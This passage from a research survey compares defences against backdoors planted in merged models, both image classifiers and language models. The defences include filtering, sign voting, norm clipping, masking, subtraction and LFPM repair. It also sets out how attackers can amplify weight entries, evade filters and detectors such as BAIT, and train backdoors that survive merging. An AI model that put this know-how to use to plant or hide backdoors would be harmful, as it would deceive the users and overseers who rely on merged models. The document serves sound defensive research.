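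A high drop rate followed by TIES is one of the least tested combinations. Li and colleagues' merge formula for DARE adds the task vectors directly, with no sign vote. Yuan and colleagues used a low drop rate. Cong and colleagues combined DARE with TIES, but they used mergekit, which skips the trim, and they didn't test different combinations of drop rate and density. The earlier arithmetic suggests that heavy random dropping leaves little for trimming to remove, but confirming this for a triggered backdoor would require varying both settings in the same merge.

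Settings that differ between layers are another gap. Users of mergekit can set a parameter separately for attention and feed-forward matrices, or change it gradually from the first layer to the last. The effect of a merge on an attack could then depend heavily on which matrices the attack changes. TrojanMerge changes only one kind of feed-forward matrix, while the RogueMerge models differ from their base only in the attention matrices. A low density set only for the feed-forward matrices would heavily trim TrojanMerge's changes but none of RogueMerge's.

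Backdoors also need more testing in large merges. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* studies the ordinary performance of merges of up to eight models with 1 to 64 billion parameters, including merges made with TIES and with DARE and TIES combined. The largest backdoored language model in the merges described above is Qwen2.5-14B, and that merge contained only two models.

### What stricter filtering costs

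Mild filtering does little harm to task performance. In the three-model Llama merges of *Merge Hijacking*, clean models scored 77.8%, 84.6% and 85.8% on the three tasks under task arithmetic. DARE at a drop rate of 0.2 changed each score by at most 0.2 points, but a filter this weak also hardly affected the attack.

Zhang and colleagues' clean merges averaged 121% of the base model's performance with the default version of TIES, slightly less than the 123% with task arithmetic. The drop was mostly in mathematics, where the score fell from 60.5 to 57.9, while instruction following didn't change. DELLA averaged 127%, so filtering doesn't always reduce performance.

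The performance lost to a very strict filter varies much more, and in the *Altair-Nidhogg* merges at 20% density it depended heavily on the merging coefficient. Raising the coefficient restores both skills and backdoors, so a fair test of strict filtering would retune the coefficient at each density and compare the attack's success at equal clean performance.

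## Which defences work when trimming and dropping do not?

The best results come from training a new model that counteracts the trigger and mixing it into the merge, but this approach has been tested only on image classifiers. For language models, a strict limit on the length of each task vector removed a backdoor trained to survive merging, but the merged model lost about half of its gain over the base model.

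### Removing the largest entries as well

Model Breadcrumbs removes the largest entries of each task vector as well as the smallest. In the toy merge, this would remove the whole backdoor from model A.

The effect was much weaker in *Merge Hijacking*'s Llama-3-8B tests. The attack success rate (ASR) was about 92%, hardly lower than the 94% under DARE, which drops weight changes regardless of their size. Clean merges scored 0.4 to 1.6 points lower with Model Breadcrumbs than with task arithmetic.

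An outlier filter removes only extreme entries, and a backdoor can work without any. Suppose the entries follow a Laplace distribution, and the filter removes the largest 1% by absolute value and keeps the rest of the top 20%. It then keeps everything between 1.6 and 4.6 times the average absolute value, or about 1.5 billion entries in a model with 8 billion weights. An attacker who doubles or triples an average-sized entry puts it inside that range.

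Doubling the backdoor part of the spread-out model A′ gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6). A filter that removes the largest entry and keeps the next two leaves two of the three backdoor entries, as many as trimming alone did. The attacker can also shrink any outliers before release.

### Counting votes and capping entries

TIES could elect signs by headcount, so that a large entry gets no more votes than a small one. In the earlier example, the attacker's entry is +4 and the five benign entries are +1 or −1 with independent signs. In a headcount without trimming, the attacker's sign would win outright in 50% of cases, tie in 31% and lose in 19%. Another option is to cap the size of each entry, for example at the largest benign magnitude. The table shows the average merged entry if a coin flip settles ties.

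| Rule | Average merged entry |
|---|---|
| TIES, magnitude vote | 1.83 |
| TIES, headcount vote | 0.81 |
| Plain average | 0.67 |
| TIES with either vote, entries capped at 1 | 0.31 |

The headcount removes most of the protection that the magnitude vote gives the attacker, but it only weakens the backdoor to about its level under plain averaging, which amplified backdoors can survive. The cap does more because it undoes the amplification. Both rules work best before trimming removes entries that the benign models could vote with. Both also treat a skill that only one model has learned the same way they treat a backdoor. None of the attack studies described so far tested either rule.

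Federated learning, where many participants train one model together and a server combines their updates each round, offers precedents. In the robust learning rate defence from 2021, the server counts the signs of the participants' updates for each weight and, if too few agree, reverses the combined update for that weight. SparseFed, from 2022, limits the size of each participant's update and applies only the largest entries of the combined update. Neurotoxin, an attack from the same year, puts the backdoor in weights that benign participants barely change, so that later training is less likely to overwrite it.

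These are only analogies, because participants in federated learning usually train for the same task, and a merge happens only once. Models for different tasks agree on the sign of a weight barely more than half the time. If the six models in the example above had to agree by at least five to one, the merge would discard 78% of the weights. Neurotoxin's idea applies more easily to merging, since TIES doesn't dilute an entry that has been trimmed from every other model.

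### Limiting the length of each task vector

Norm clipping, another technique from federated learning, shortens any task vector τ that is longer than a limit C:

τ′ = τ · min(1, C / ‖τ‖)

Zhang and colleagues tested it on their RogueMerge backdoor, using task arithmetic on Llama-3-8B. Utility here is the merged model's average score relative to the base model.

| Length limit | ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|
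| None | 99.3% | 132% |
| 1.5 | 80% | 130% |
| 1.0 | 40.5% | 123% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 112% |

Whether this trade-off is prohibitive, as Zhang and colleagues call it, depends on the comparison. A merge with no attack and no clipping has a utility of 123%, the same as the attacked merge at a clipping limit of 1.0. At a limit of 0.5, the merged model still beats the base model by 12%, compared with 23% at 1.0. A user worried about backdoors may find that loss acceptable.

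Clipping probably works because it pushes the effective merging coefficient below the range that the attacker trained for. An attacker who expected clipping could train with shorter vectors, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. Clipping was also less effective against their attacks without a trigger. At the strictest limit, the merged model still answered 29.5% of harmful requests, down from 69.8%, and revealed its hidden instructions in 66% of attempts, down from 78%.

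### Masking weights that react to a disturbance

*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Defense-Aware Merging (DAM), which chooses which weight changes to discard by testing how they affect the model's behaviour. DAM learns one mask for weights where the tasks interfere with each other and another for weights that react strongly to an artificial disturbance of the input, which stands in for the trigger. It then returns the masked weights to their base values. The defender does not need to know the trigger, but does need unlabelled test images for every task and enough computing power to optimise the masks.

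The main test merged six CLIP image classifiers, two of which had backdoors made with TrojViT, an attack designed for this type of network. The attacker's two tasks both use overhead photographs, taken from satellites in EuroSAT and mostly from aircraft in RESISC45. Fisher merging, included for comparison, weights each parameter by its estimated importance to each model. Concrete learns a mask designed only to reduce interference between models.

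| Merging method | ASR, two backdoored tasks | Clean accuracy, all six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 92.8% | 72.3% |
| TIES | 99.4% | 74.6% |
| Fisher merging | 59.6% | 76.3% |
| Concrete | 70.8% | 85.9% |
| DAM | 64.5% | 85.2% |

TIES did worst of these five methods. DAM had an attack success rate (ASR) 35 points lower than TIES and was also more accurate, but most of that gain didn't come from its mask against backdoors, since Concrete did nearly as well without one. Fisher merging had a lower ASR than DAM but was much less accurate.

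The average also combines two very different results. On RESISC45, DAM left an ASR of 43%, about the same as a clean model's 42%, so hardly any of the backdoor remained. On EuroSAT, the ASR was 86%, compared with 24% for a clean model.

Adding the second mask lowered the average ASR across all tasks from 44.8% to 36.1% when four of the six models had backdoors, but only from 37.7% to 35.8% when two did.

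*Cut the Deadwood Out* (2024) replaces whole modules of a suspicious model with those of one other model, called a proxy, instead of resetting single weights. The defender looks for modules that contribute much more to the attack than to normal performance, and swaps them as long as normal performance drops only a little. This requires no training, but the defender must be able to estimate how much a module contributes to an attack they haven't seen.

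### Subtracting a backdoor that the defender trained

Pawlak and colleagues tried to remove an unknown backdoor by subtracting a known one. The defender trains two models on any dataset, one clean and one that reacts to a simple trigger such as a white square, and subtracts the resulting backdoor vector from the merge. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, target class or data.

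The method relies on different backdoors changing the weights in similar ways. Pawlak and colleagues found cosine similarities of 0.50 to 0.67 between the backdoor vectors of *BadMerging* and BadNets, but part of this similarity could come from how the vectors were calculated. If they subtracted the same clean model from both backdoored ones, that model's random training differences would appear in both vectors. Even two unrelated backdoors could then have a similarity of about 0.5.

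The table shows how the subtraction affected the ASR of two versions of the attack from *BadMerging*, the original and one strengthened with a sparse backdoor vector, in merges of ten models for the same task.

| Attack and dataset | No defence | White square subtracted | BadNets trigger subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, CIFAR100 | 27.3% | 20.7% | 16.6% |
| Sparse vector, CIFAR100 | 97.2% | 94.7% | 89.2% |
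| Original, ImageNet100 | 84.0% | 66.8% | 65.3% |
| Sparse vector, ImageNet100 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The defence lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.4 points. But it weakened only the original attack, and the CIFAR100 rate without a defence already had a standard deviation of 12 points. The sparse vector is the sum of five backdoor vectors, so subtracting one of ordinary size leaves most of it in place.

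*From Parameters to Feature Space*, which proposes a competing defence, found a much worse trade-off in merges of six models for different tasks. Subtracting the white-square vector at twice its normal strength lowered BadMerging's ASR from 98% to 64% but also cut clean accuracy from 63.6% to 42.9%. On the larger ViT-L/14, the ASR rose from 85% to 90%. The doubled strength probably explains much of the lost accuracy, although the researchers tuned the strength and chose this value as the best balance.

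### Training a model that counteracts the trigger

*From Parameters to Feature Space*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, describes the competing defence, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM). LFPM repairs the finished merge in four steps. The defender needs the merge's weights, the base model and some labelled images, which in the tests were 10,000 random images from ImageNet, a general photo collection.

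1. Split the merged model's internal representation of an image into a large part that predicts the label and a small part that doesn't. The small part has 16 of 512 dimensions.
2. Search for a few extra input vectors, called a prompt, that change the small part as a trigger might and leave the rest alone.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the base model to classify images correctly with and without this prompt. During this training, mix its representations with those of the merged model, so that it learns to correct the merged model's errors.
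4. Combine the two models: θ(repaired) = θ(base) + (1 − α) τ(merged) + α τ(new).

Step 3 relies on an approximation. When two models share a base, mixing their weights gives roughly the same representations as mixing their representations directly. The defender can therefore train against the final combination without building it at every step.

The main test used the BadMerging attack to make six-model merges misclassify other cars as an Acura. The LFPM defence worked about equally well with all four merging methods.

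| Merging method | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 98.4% | 0.5% | 63.6% | 58.7% |
| Plain average | 96.4% | 0.9% | 58.3% | 55.6% |
| TIES | 99.7% | 1.1% | 59.4% | 56.5% |
| DELLA | 99.8% | 1.2% | 62.0% | 57.4% |

Two of the six tasks account for almost all of the lost accuracy under task arithmetic. Accuracy fell from 62% to 46% on satellite photographs and from 43% to 33% on traffic signs, while no other task lost more than 3 points. The repair halves the merged task vector at α = 0.5, and these two tasks probably depend most on what fine-tuning added to the base model.

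Halving also dilutes the backdoor, but this can't explain the whole result, because a version of LFPM without the parts of step 3 that prepare the new model for mixing left the ASR at 40%. Dilution may matter more in the test against LoBAM, where α was 0.8 and only a fifth of the merged task vector remained. In that test, LFPM reduced the ASR from 86% to 3.8%, and two simpler training methods did slightly better, at 3.2% and 3.1%.

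The researchers also built an attack to defeat LFPM. It trains the backdoor so that the model represents triggered images like normal images of the target class, but the ASR after repair rose only to 2.4%. LFPM was less effective at removing the trigger's effect on other tasks. In LoBAM merges, the trigger changed the predicted class of 59% of images from those tasks before the repair. After the repair, it still changed 27%, including half of the traffic signs.

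The theory doesn't fully cover these results, because after training the approximation behind step 3 held only for α between about 0.6 and 1, and the BadMerging tests used 0.5. The repair took about 19 minutes, compared with 3.7 hours for the subtraction defence, which requires training two models. Repairing a large language model this way would take far longer, and there is no evidence yet that it would work.

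### RogueMerge against detection and repair

Zhang and colleagues' other defence tests on RogueMerge also used task arithmetic. Fine-tuning the attacker's model on clean instruction data before merging lowered the ASR only from 99.3% to 98.3%. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another's outputs, lowered it to 59.8% when the teacher was a smaller instruction-following model, while utility fell only from 132% to 130%. That is a better result than the mildest norm clipping achieved for the same loss of utility, but the backdoor still worked more than half the time.

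Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of tampering in the weights by comparing each task vector's direction with those of the others. In the attack on harmful requests, the malicious vector's average cosine distance was 0.963, within the benign range of 0.963 to 0.980. Grouping the vectors by similarity didn't separate malicious from benign ones either. Both tests are fairly simple. Zhang and colleagues didn't try the more successful LoRA detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which uses other statistics.

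Two tools that search for backdoors also failed. BAIT reconstructs suspicious outputs from the probabilities a model assigns to words. It gave the attacker's web address a score of 0.38, below the alarm threshold of 0.85. GenLLMGuard tries to recover the trigger itself, but the real one wasn't among its top 20 candidates. Zhang and colleagues think that training under simulated merges weakens the output pattern BAIT depends on.

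### What to check before and after merging

The simplest check, running the advertised benchmark on every downloaded model, catches the amplified LoBAM language models but not RogueMerge.

A user can also test each model with harmful requests and other known attack prompts. This exposes an attack that works without a trigger, but the attacker can add one. When Zhang and colleagues added a trigger, the malicious model answered about as many trigger-free harmful requests as a clean model, both before and after merging. With the trigger, the attack was only 4 points less successful than the original version.

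Checks on separate models can also miss attacks that only become active in the merge, such as MergeBackdoor from Wang and colleagues, so the user has to test the merged model too. Such a test would expose TrojanMerge because it needs no trigger. Li and colleagues point out that input filters can't detect this attack, since without a trigger there is no visible patch or odd word to find.

*Merge Hijacking* reports tests of two defences that run while the merged model is in use and one that repairs its weights. Rewriting each prompt with GPT-3.5 Turbo often removed the trigger word and lowered the ASR from 100% to between 38% and 45%. Clean scores fell by at most 1.8 points, but every prompt required a call to another model. CleanGen compares the merged model's words with those of a reference model and replaces suspicious ones. It completely stopped the backdoor that made the model write a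 fixed word, but accuracy on hate-speech detection fell from 85% to 57%. When the backdoor flipped the classification instead, CleanGen left an ASR of 70% or more. The repair fine-tuned the merged model on 300 clean examples and pruned a fifth of its weights, but the ASR stayed at 100%.

Adding more models can help against a backdoor that is inactive before merging. Chen and colleagues tested such a backdoor in plain averages of two to seven models.

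| Models merged | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 91.7% | 87.5% | 16.7% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |

The drop between three and four models is steep, which makes sense for an attack that works only if merging pushes the model across a boundary. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could offset the dilution by amplifying the weights most important to the backdoor.
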